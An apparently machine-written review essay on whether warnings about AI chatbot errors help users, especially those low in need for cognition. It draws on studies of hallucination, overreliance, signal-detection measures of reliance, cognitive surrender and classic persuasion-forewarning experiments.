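# Who Benefits from Warnings about AI Errors

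## What a warning about AI errors is meant to do

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. Google shows Gemini users the line "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* describes as a persistent footnote to conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish help pages with similar warnings, and some schools and employers teach people to expect errors. These companies, schools and employers all assume that people who know a chatbot can be wrong will treat its answers differently.

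Someone who likes picking arguments apart may need only a warning to start checking AI answers, while someone who wants to finish a task may read the same warning and carry on as before. Psychologists call a stable disposition to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking *need for cognition*. If warnings work mainly on people with a high need for cognition, they do least for low-effort users, meaning people who, by disposition or circumstance, spend little effort on checking AI answers.

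An AI error is any output that is wrong, such as a bad sum, an outdated price or code that fails. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the narrower term "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, which they treat as a special case of error. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They call this an *extrinsic* hallucination because it contradicts the training data or the outside world. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the user's own prompt, as when the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A user can catch the miscount by looking at the word, but needs another source to check the birthday.

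Errors of this sort are more likely on obscure facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The wording of an answer may give no sign of this weakness. Worse, people tend to treat an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers.

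### Four ways to prepare users for errors

A *general warning*, or disclaimer, states that an AI system can be wrong without identifying which answers are wrong. The Gemini footnote is a clear example. In *Google Gemini*, a page of interface-design guidance, Microsoft presents the footnote as a way to make users less likely to accept AI output when they shouldn't, but cautions that such techniques can backfire. Researchers call it *forewarning* when users see a warning before the message or answer it concerns.

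Longer warnings carry more information. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotations and references to non-existent sources among the likely faults, and adds that the model's confidence doesn't indicate its reliability. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, Anthropic mentions current events and authoritative-looking quotations, and asks users to scrutinise high-stakes advice. Either page gives readers some idea of where to look for errors, but they have to find the page first, whereas they don't have to search for the footnote.

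A *specific cue* signals that a particular answer, or part of one, may be wrong or needs checking. One example, which Microsoft describes on a companion page of the same title, is Gemini's "Double-check response" feature. It compares an answer with Google search results and highlights individual statements in green, in orange or not at all, depending on how similar the results are. A phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…" is also a specific cue when it opens a particular answer, but it becomes a disclaimer if it opens every answer.

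*AI literacy training* teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. It takes time in advance, and its effect depends on what people remember when they have to judge an answer on their own. A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface step that makes users think before accepting a suggestion, for instance by requiring their own answer first. This takes time at the moment of use.

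Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort measures such as warnings and cues by whether they provide information, engage the user's thinking or develop the user's skill. Warnings and cues both provide information, but users have to do very different things with them, because a cue already narrows down where to look.

### From doubt to decision

A warning about AI errors helps only if the user acts on it, because the warning doesn't correct the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle chatbot errors while trying to complete a task. It separates *skepticism* (recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking), *verification* (checking it against another source) and *reliance* (letting it affect the decision). It also distinguishes attempted from successful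 verification, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error. The full sequence is therefore to doubt the answer, check it, find the error and change the decision. Not everyone completes these steps, as some people doubt an answer but use it anyway, and others reject it without checking.

Doubting a response is the step that takes the least effort, but it still requires some attention. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways a user may come to doubt a response. The user may notice an inconsistency or a conflict with what they already know, which requires close reading and some prior knowledge. Or they may remember that certain kinds of content, such as citations or numerical claims, are wrong more often. In cooperative conversation, people seldom ask themselves whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with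 LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reported checking answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". That rule misses errors that look correct. A general warning is meant to supply the missing prompt, but it applies equally to every answer, and since hardly anyone will check them all, the user still has to choose which ones to check.

Checking means leaving the task, opening another source and reading it, and many people do not do this. In the *Calibrated Trust* study, 11% of participants said they did not verify content at all. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. The group is small and the answers are self-reported. Both rates were lower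 than for search engines and health websites, so less checking did not come with a greater willingness to follow the advice.

Users may also check an answer less often when it looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, an analysis of conversations with Claude, compares conversations in which the model produced an artifact, such as a document or a piece of code, with those in which it did not. Users gave more instructions in the artifact conversations, but they less often checked facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or asked the model to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). The analysis can only detect checking that appears in the conversation, so it misses cases where someone runs the code elsewhere.

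Even users who doubt an AI's answer and make an effort to question it may not check it against another source. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, watched 77 people rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot into which the researchers had planted plausible falsehoods. In the ranking task, nine participants showed a pattern that appeared only among users who accepted a lot of misinformation. They paused, went back to the chatbot and challenged it with questions like "But there is no air on the moon?", then gave in. One wrote of having discussed the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues call this monitoring without control, meaning that the person senses something is off but does not turn to an outside source. They suggest time pressure,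 weak motivation, the persuasiveness of the AI and the effort of checking as possible reasons. The researchers had set up the chatbot to stick to its falsehoods when challenged, so questioning it could not help these participants as it might with a model that sometimes backs down.

Checking an answer successfully takes knowledge and judgement as well as time. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a chatbot answer, four correct and four wrong. They logged link clicks and web searches separately from the final answers, so they could see attempts to check even when those attempts changed nothing. One participant reported verifying carefully through web search and feeling very confident, but scored 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two options.

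At the last step, the user has to give up the answer and perhaps redo the work built on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance is an action rather than a feeling. Trust guides it, but so does the wish to save time and reduce workload, so a person whose trust has dropped may keep using the answer.

Some invented numbers show how the later steps in the chain limit a warning's effect. Suppose a user doubts a quarter of the wrong answers, checks half of those, finds the error in three-quarters of the checks and acts on nine-tenths of the errors found. The user then corrects 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 8%, of the wrong answers. A warning that doubles the doubt but doesn't change the other steps raises this to 17%, leaving five in six wrong answers uncorrected. Even 17% is presumably too high,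 because the newly doubted answers seem less suspicious, so the user has less reason to check them.

A general warning encourages doubt but leaves the other steps to the user, which may be part of why Blanchard and colleagues find its effects the weakest and most mixed of those they review. It is hard to tell from the research which step fails, because all 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning lowers reliance in a study that measures only reliance, users may have checked more, or they may simply have rejected the AI's answers more often.

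### Telling caution from judgement

Separating those two possibilities requires counting right answers as well as wrong ones. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong AI answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

These definitions depend on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, so a sensible decision can count as overreliance. Passi and colleagues take an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI happens to be wrong, the person has overrelied by the definition above, although following it was plainly the sensible policy. Overreliance in this sense is a count of the AI errors that people accepted,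 even if accepting them was reasonable. The definitions also treat each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, but long chatbot answers are often a mix of both.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, splits a person's behaviour into two quantities. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. Let HR (the hit rate) be the share of right answers a person accepts and FAR (the false alarm rate) the share of wrong answers they accept. *Discrimination*, how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones, is

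$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FAR})$$

and the *response criterion*, their overall readiness to accept answers of either kind, is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FAR})].$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. The value of c is negative if a person leans towards accepting answers and positive if they lean towards rejecting them.

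In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives two users the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Before seeing a warning, each user accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. After seeing it, User A accepts 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, while User B accepts 90% and 45%. An outcome is good if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and bad otherwise.

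| | Before the warning | User A, after | User B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 64 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Good outcomes (of 100) | 78 | 73 | 83 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Criterion, c | −0.90 | −0.48 | −0.58 |

Both users accept fewer wrong answers after the warning, so a study that measured only overreliance would count the warning as a success for each of them. But only B is better off. A has become more suspicious of every answer without getting better at telling which ones are wrong, and has five fewer good outcomes than before. A person who accepted all 100 answers unread would have 80 good outcomes, more than A has after the warning and more than either user had before it.

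A's caution avoids three wrong answers but also rejects eight right ones. It can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a museum's opening hours.

The balance also depends on how accurate the AI is. With the same acceptance rates, A's new habits would beat the old ones if more than 40 of the 100 answers were wrong. As systems improve, blanket suspicion does more harm. This matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers often plant far more errors than users normally meet. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, and in a test like that A would do slightly better with the new habits than with the old ones.

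Even before any warning, real users differ considerably in how well they tell right AI answers from wrong ones and in how readily they accept them. In that study, participants who saw no uncertainty information accepted about 82% of the right answers and about half of the wrong ones (47% or 52%, depending on the analysis). Their d′ was therefore 0.9 to 1, and they clearly leaned towards acceptance. Berger and colleagues looked at ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, and counted only the cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a criterion that favours rejection. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so these people were already rejecting a good deal of sound advice, and a warning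 that only made them more suspicious would have led them to reject more of it.

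## Need for cognition, and who follows wrong AI answers without a warning

Need for cognition (NFC), which the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty defined in 1982, is a person's motivation to think, not their ability, so someone can enjoy thinking and still be bad at puzzles. People with a low NFC rely more on shortcuts such as rules of thumb, as Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf explain in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (2018). A chatbot's answer is a convenient shortcut, so one would expect these people to accept more wrong answers. Some research supports this, but people with a high NFC seem to do better partly because they ask the chatbot less often.

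### How researchers measure need for cognition

Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements about thinking and kept the 34 that best separated university staff, whom they expected to score high, from assembly-line workers, whom they expected to score low. In 1984 they and a colleague cut the list to 18 statements, and scores on the two versions correlate at 0.95. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. One of the 18 is "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and agreeing with it lowers the score. Another describes preferring a difficult, important task to a less important one that takes little thought. Scores rise with education, as expected from how Cacioppo and Petty chose the statements. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between scores and education in a British sample.

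People answer the different statements consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this with a maximum of 1, is usually between 0.80 and 0.90. Scores also change little over the years. *A longitudinal study on the stability of the need for cognition* (2018) reports small individual changes. Younger people's scores were more likely to rise than middle-aged people's, and older people's were more likely to fall.

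The questionnaire is only useful here if it predicts what people do. High scorers prefer a complicated number-circling task to a simple one, and they get better grades. *Development of Need for cognition* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.20 with academic achievement, so NFC accounts for about 4% of the variation in achievement between students. Schoolwork rewards thinking directly, so if the link is this modest there, it is unlikely to be very strong for checking chatbot answers.

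Researchers who study AI use often ask only a few of the questions. Shaw and Nave (2026) used five in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, as did Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*. The six statements that Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues selected give similar results to the full 18 and take 43 seconds on average instead of 115. But unvalidated short versions have missed known effects. In one large replication project, researchers used six statements and failed to find a classic effect of NFC on how much the strength of an argument matters. Others then found the effect with all 18. When a study with a short questionnaire finds no link between NFC and reliance on AI, noisy measurement is one possible reason.

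The wording of the statements causes a further problem, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Schroeders and colleagues (2024), in *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization*, combined 87 samples with 90,215 people and found that this tendency best explained the distortions in their answers. Half of the 18 statements are negative, so indiscriminate agreement largely cancels out. It cancels out less in a short version made up mostly of positive statements. This could matter for research on AI, since a person who agrees with most statements might also agree with a chatbot.

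### Traits that resemble need for cognition

NFC is easily confused with other traits that could also affect how people treat AI answers. One is cognitive reflection, the habit of rejecting a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In a standard test question, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people think of 100. The table shows how closely NFC is related to cognitive reflection and five other traits.

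| Trait | What it means | Correlation with NFC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | Getting past a tempting wrong answer | 0.26 | Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues |
| Fluid intelligence | Ability to solve unfamiliar problems | Between −0.19 and 0.18 | Shaw and Nave |
| Need for closure | Wanting a definite answer rather than continued uncertainty | Between −0.19 and 0.18 | Shaw and Nave |
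| AI literacy | Understanding AI systems and their limits (self-rated) | 0.32 | Pitts and colleagues |
| Domain knowledge | Here, knowledge of programming (self-rated) | 0.49 | Pitts and colleagues |
| Trust in AI | Belief that the AI is dependable | 0.00 | Pitts and colleagues |

The link between need for cognition (NFC) and intelligence may be somewhat stronger than the table suggests. Shaw and Nave used a two-minute test, whereas Chiesi (2018) found moderate correlations between a ten-item NFC questionnaire and various measures of cognitive skill. But none of these correlations is high enough to use one trait as a measure of another. Someone who enjoys thinking but knows no medicine may study a chatbot's medical answer closely and still miss an error that an uninterested pharmacist would notice immediately. NFC is also distinct from trust, since among the programming students Pitts and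 colleagues tested, those who enjoyed thinking trusted the chatbot as much as the others did.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking.

In their Study 1, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven puzzles like the one about widgets. 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way.

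People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about −1.1, so participants could somewhat tell right answers from wrong ones but were strongly inclined to accept both. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

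The figure of 80% overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without an assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted it would have done equally well alone, they would have missed about 54 of every 100 puzzles on which they saw a wrong answer. With the assistant, they missed at least 80. That is still a large effect, but it is closer to 26 puzzles in 100 than to 80. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone surrendered, because a participant who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake as the assistant would look identical in the data.

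### Avoiding the assistant or rejecting its answer

Shaw and Nave then compared participants with different traits. They report odds ratios, which here show how the odds of an outcome change when a trait rises by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| Trait | Consulting the assistant | Answering correctly when it was faulty | Following a wrong answer after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
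| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |

People with a higher need for cognition (NFC) were more likely to answer correctly when the assistant was faulty. The odds ratio was 1.86, which would raise a 32% chance of a correct answer to about 46%. They also consulted the assistant less. An odds ratio of 0.65 would lower a 53% chance of consulting it to about 42%. But among participants who had seen a wrong answer, NFC did not reliably predict who followed it (p = 0.41). This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.36 to 1.51. One standard deviation more NFC could have cut the odds of following a wrong answer by nearly two-thirds or raised them by half.

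In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition (NFC) seem to have owed at least some of their advantage to not asking the AI, since a wrong answer can't mislead someone who never asks for it. Their advantage therefore doesn't by itself show that they check AI answers more carefully, as is commonly assumed of people who enjoy thinking. A disclaimer under a chatbot's reply addresses people who have already asked. Study 1 has clear results on how trust and intelligence are related to looking at replies critically, but not on how NFC is.

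On average across the two kinds of puzzle, people with access to the assistant got about 51% right, five points more than people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. By these figures, access would have lowered accuracy only if the assistant had been wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. Current chatbots are wrong far less often than that on short puzzles, so someone who avoids them misses a lot of correct answers.

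### Low effort as a trait and as a circumstance

People also put little effort into checking when they are in a hurry, tired or working on something unimportant, whatever their NFC. Shaw and Nave tested the effect of a time limit in Study 2, with 485 participants. Everyone had the assistant for all but one randomly chosen puzzle, and 228 people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% on the puzzle without the assistant, and from 52% to 39% on the others. Participants who had consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67%) than without it (80%), though the difference between the 3-point and 13-point drops could be due to chance.

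Shaw and Nave found no sign that the time limit changed how NFC related to consulting the assistant or following it. People high in NFC may therefore respond to time pressure much as others do. Stakes also mattered in a third study, where participants who received feedback and payment for correct answers rejected about twice as many wrong AI answers as the others did. A safeguard that works only for people who make an effort can thus fail someone on a busy day even if it works for them when they have more time.

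The evidence on NFC is less clear in Study 2 than in Study 1. People with higher NFC again tended to consult the assistant less, but the result was not significant (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave also compared people who used the assistant at least twice with those who used it once or never, and found lower average NFC among the frequent users (3.36 against 3.57). They report this difference as highly significant, but their test appears to count each puzzle as a separate person, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

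NFC did not significantly predict following the assistant in Study 2 either (p = 0.16), whereas trust strongly did. However, this analysis combined right and wrong answers, so it is a poor test of whether people with a high NFC are better at spotting errors. A careful user should follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and these effects would partly cancel out.

Combining all three studies with a small online sample, 1,372 people in total, gives a more informative result. When participants consulted a faulty assistant, they followed it in 73% of cases, overrode it and answered correctly in 20%, and overrode it but still answered wrongly in 7%. Participants with higher NFC had lower odds of following the assistant rather than correctly overriding it (odds ratio 0.46). So the unclear result in Study 1 may be partly due to too little data.

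Even this doesn't show that people with a high NFC check more. Participants had to solve the puzzle to override the assistant correctly, and people with a high NFC tend to be better at such puzzles, so they may have already known the answer. NFC also mattered less than trust in the combined data. A higher NFC slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between puzzles where the assistant was right and those where it was wrong (odds ratio 0.83), while higher trust widened it considerably (2.81).

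### When the answer is already on the screen

In the puzzle experiments, participants could avoid the chatbot's errors by not using the chat window. Pitts and colleagues instead showed a chatbot's recommendation and reasoning beside every problem. They asked 432 students on computing courses at the University of Florida what each of 14 short pieces of Python code would output. Eight recommendations were correct and six contained deliberate errors. This design is closer to how people see AI answers in a search engine or a code editor, where the answer appears before they decide whether they want one.

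The students accepted 97.6% of the correct recommendations and 86.0% of the wrong ones. They made the appropriate choice 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57% they would have scored by accepting all 14 recommendations without reading them.

NFC was almost unrelated to this score (a correlation of 0.04), as were AI literacy (0.03) and self-rated knowledge of programming (−0.04). When nearly everyone accepts nearly everything, there is less variation for any trait to predict. But that can't be the whole explanation, because students who trusted the chatbot more tended to make worse choices (a correlation of −0.42 between trust and the score).

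It is unclear what caused what, though, because Pitts and colleagues asked about trust after the task. Students who trusted the chatbot may have checked its answers less, or students who caught its mistakes may have lost trust in it. Shaw and Nave also measured trust afterwards, so the same uncertainty applies to their results. This is less of a problem for NFC, because noticing a few chatbot errors is unlikely to change how much someone enjoys thinking.

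Pitts and colleagues did find that the link between trust and the score depended on NFC (p = 0.040). Students with an NFC one standard deviation higher scored about 1.5 percentage points better if their trust was one standard deviation below average, and about half a point worse if it was one standard deviation above. These differences are tiny, since a single problem was worth 7 points. NFC was one of four traits they tested this way, which makes a chance result more likely. They found a similar pattern for AI literacy, with slightly stronger evidence (p = 0.014).

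If the pattern is real, enjoying thinking helps only people who already have some doubt about the AI. That would be encouraging for warnings, which are meant to create doubt, but it would also mean that they help people with a high NFC most. The pattern is weak evidence because the differences are so small. It also comes from comparing students who happened to differ in trust, and a student who doubts the AI because of a warning may not behave like one who doubted it from the start.

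### Checking as a habit

Neither of these research teams recorded whether people looked anything up, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

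Most people either always checked or never did. Not counting other AI tools, 82 participants looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, together 73% of the sample. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of opening an ordinary website on a given question was over 99% for a person one standard deviation above the average tendency to check and under 1% for a person one standard deviation below it. The question being asked made practically no difference to whether people checked.

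Participants were also no more likely to look up a wrong answer than a correct one (p = 0.92). They checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief led them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. When asked how they decided, 115 people described checking only under certain conditions, yet at least 61 of them must have opened ordinary websites either every time or never. People may believe they choose what to check when they are following a habit.

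Trust was again the best predictor among the traits that Yazan and colleagues measured. One standard deviation more trust in chatbots was associated with more than 90% lower odds of opening an ordinary website, although here too the researchers asked about trust after the task. Familiarity with AI terms and tools did not predict who checked, but it did predict who got the answer right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because these participants were better at judging what they found. People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be less true of simpler facts, because web sources often disagree on the questions used in the study.

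Participants sent the chatbot fewer follow-up messages as the experiment went on, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to survey fatigue. But they opened outside sources no less often. Six questions may be too few for fatigue to reduce checking.

The sample probably contained too few low-effort users. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install a browser extension. The researchers also removed participants who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This is a common way to exclude careless survey-takers, but people who quickly accept every answer are also the kind of users a disclaimer is meant to help. The share of people who never check the chatbot's answers is probably higher outside the experiment.

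Yazan and colleagues did not measure NFC, so their data can't confirm that the 82 people who always checked had a high NFC or that the 63 who never did had a low one. Some of those who always checked may have done so because they distrusted chatbots. One participant wrote that chatbots were "mostly wrong", which is a reason to check whether or not someone enjoys thinking.

### Predicting who errs and predicting who benefits

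Even if NFC predicts who accepts wrong answers, it might not predict who benefits from a warning. In an invented example, users with low NFC accept 80% of wrong answers and users with high NFC accept 60%. The table gives three ways a warning could change these rates.

| | Low NFC | High NFC | Who benefits more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before the warning | 80% | 60% | |
| After the warning, case 1 | 70% | 50% | Neither group |
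| After the warning, case 2 | 60% | 55% | Low NFC |
| After the warning, case 3 | 78% | 40% | High NFC |

In all three cases, users with low NFC make more mistakes than the others both before and after the warning, so NFC predicts errors. But the warning helps both groups equally in the first case, narrows the gap between them in the second and widens it in the third.

Each outcome is plausible. Users with a high NFC may already take the precautions described in a warning, or may avoid the chatbot altogether, so a warning has less to improve. Users with a low NFC accept more wrong answers and so have more to gain, but they may be the least willing to follow advice that takes effort. A line of small print might not change anyone's behavior if the habit is as fixed as the one Yazan and colleagues recorded. Neither they, nor Pitts and colleagues, nor Shaw and Nave compared people who saw a warning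 with people who did not, so their findings are compatible with all three outcomes.

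## What persuasion research predicts about forewarning

Psychologists have run experiments on forewarning since at least 1961, mostly by telling some people that a speaker was about to argue against their views. The results and the theories behind them give some reason to expect that a warning about AI errors will affect people with a high need for cognition (NFC) differently from other people, although the experiments did not involve chatbots.

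### Two routes to a changed mind

The main theory comes from Petty and Cacioppo, who also defined NFC. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) starts from the idea that people want correct opinions but can't examine everything they hear. Petty and Cacioppo use *elaboration* to mean thinking carefully about the information that bears on an issue, including comparing it with what one already knows. Elaboration depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the topic affects the person, and in people with a high NFC. Ability depends on such things as knowledge, freedom from distraction and how clear the message is.

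People with enough motivation and ability to think about a message take the *central route* and judge its arguments on their merits. If either is missing, they take the *peripheral route* and rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise. Petty and Cacioppo compare this with two students in an exam. One has studied and thinks through every option, while the other doesn't know the material, or doesn't care, and relies on rules like "a" seldom being the correct answer. The number of arguments can also be a cue. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) cites an experiment in which people who seemed to rely on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

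Careful thinking can be one-sided. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, in which people notice both the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, from biased elaboration, in which they mostly produce thoughts that favor one side. So a warning that makes people think harder about a message could help them judge it better, or it could just make them more determined to criticize it.

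The classic NFC result comes from a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo and colleagues, in which students considered a proposal for a comprehensive exam, supported by either strong or weak arguments. Students with a high NFC liked the proposal more when the arguments were strong, while the strength of the arguments made less difference to those with a low NFC. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, shows this pattern. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion* (Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues, 1986) also found that people with a high NFC were more likely to think about a message.

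People with a high need for cognition won't necessarily be better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, because thinking harder won't by itself expose an invented birthday the way that thinking about a weak argument exposes its flaws.

People with a low need for cognition can think as much and as well as other people when a situation strongly calls for it, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Need for Cognition*. A one-line warning in small print probably doesn't call for it strongly enough.

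Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the idea of two routes and argue that cues and arguments are both evidence. In their view, cues seemed to work better on unmotivated people because experimenters tended to make the cues short and the arguments long. If they are right, the length of a warning matters a good deal. A user who dislikes effortful thinking might read a one-line footnote but skip a help page that explains which answers to doubt.

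### Warning people about a speech

Researchers have mainly used two kinds of forewarning. A *topic-and-position* warning tells people what the speaker will argue, for example that the university should raise fees, so they can prepare objections in advance. A warning of *persuasive intent* tells them only that the speaker wants to change their minds. They can't prepare objections to a position they don't know, but they can listen more critically, or resist because they dislike being pushed.

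Timing affects warnings of persuasive intent differently from warnings of a message's topic and position. Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned people either ten minutes before a message or immediately before it. The intent warning reduced persuasion in both cases, but the topic-and-position warning did so only with the delay, which fits the idea that people used the ten minutes to think of objections.

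Petty and Cacioppo published two experiments on topic-and-position warnings in 1977 and one on intent warnings in 1979. In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) converted the results to a common scale, *d*, the difference between two groups' average attitudes, measured in standard deviations. A negative *d* here means the warned group resisted.

In the 1977 experiments, warned participants wrote down their thoughts before an expert's message on an issue that affected them. They ended up further from the expert's position than a comparison group that received neither a warning nor a message, with effects of −0.74 (120 people) and −0.75 (45 people). The writing task may explain part of this, because it made participants think about the issue even if the warning alone would not have.

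In the 1979 experiment, 116 students heard a message about a new university policy. Some learned beforehand that the speaker meant to persuade them. For some the policy would take effect soon, and for others only in the distant future. The warning had an overall effect of −0.50, but almost all of it came from students the policy would soon affect.

| Students in the 1979 experiment | People | Effect of the warning (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
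|---|---|---|---|
| Policy would affect them soon | 41 | −1.32 | −1.99 to −0.64 |
| Policy lay in the distant future | 75 | −0.17 | −0.63 to 0.28 |

Everyone in a warned group got the same warning. Students with a personal stake used it, but there is no clear sign that the others did.

### The combined evidence

Wood and Quinn combined 17 experiments that measured attitudes after the message. The average effect was −0.38, which means a typical warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of unwarned people. In seven experiments that allowed the comparison, people who got both a warning and a message were still closer to the speaker's position than people who got neither (*d* = 0.21).

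Intent warnings (−0.45) and topic-and-position warnings (−0.42) had similar average effects, which suggests that the type of warning matters less than what people do with it. This doesn't contradict Hass and Grady, who found a difference between the two types only when the message immediately followed the warning.

Across six experiments, forewarning had an average effect of −0.92 on topics that mattered to people and −0.01 on topics that didn't. The size of that gap is uncertain because the groups were small (10 to 38 people) and two experiments by a single team found very large effects, −2.31 and −2.70, on the topics that mattered. Still, the difference was in the same direction in five of the six experiments.

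A footnote in Wood and Quinn is especially relevant to AI errors. They found no significant difference in a warning's effect between messages with strong arguments and messages with weak ones. If warnings made people better judges, they should reduce agreement with weak arguments more than agreement with strong ones. The comparison could easily have missed a real difference, because it used a small number of experiments that also differed in other ways. Still, the result looks more like general resistance than better judgement.

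Warnings can also make people agree more with a message before they hear it. In 20 experiments that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people on average moved *towards* the position they expected to hear (*d* = 0.37). The average shift was 0.71 when they expected an expert and −0.04 when they expected a peer. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since a message can't persuade someone who already agrees with it. When the researchers cancelled the message, the shift largely disappeared. On topics that mattered to people, they moved away from the speaker's position instead.

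### What it takes to argue back

Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people resist mainly by counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to the message and reasons for their own view. Counterarguing takes time, motivation and knowledge.

The evidence on time comes from experiments in which researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message. In three such experiments, the warning had no significant effect (0.20). When people instead had to list their thoughts in the interval, the effect was larger (−0.64), although the difference from experiments without thought-listing could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

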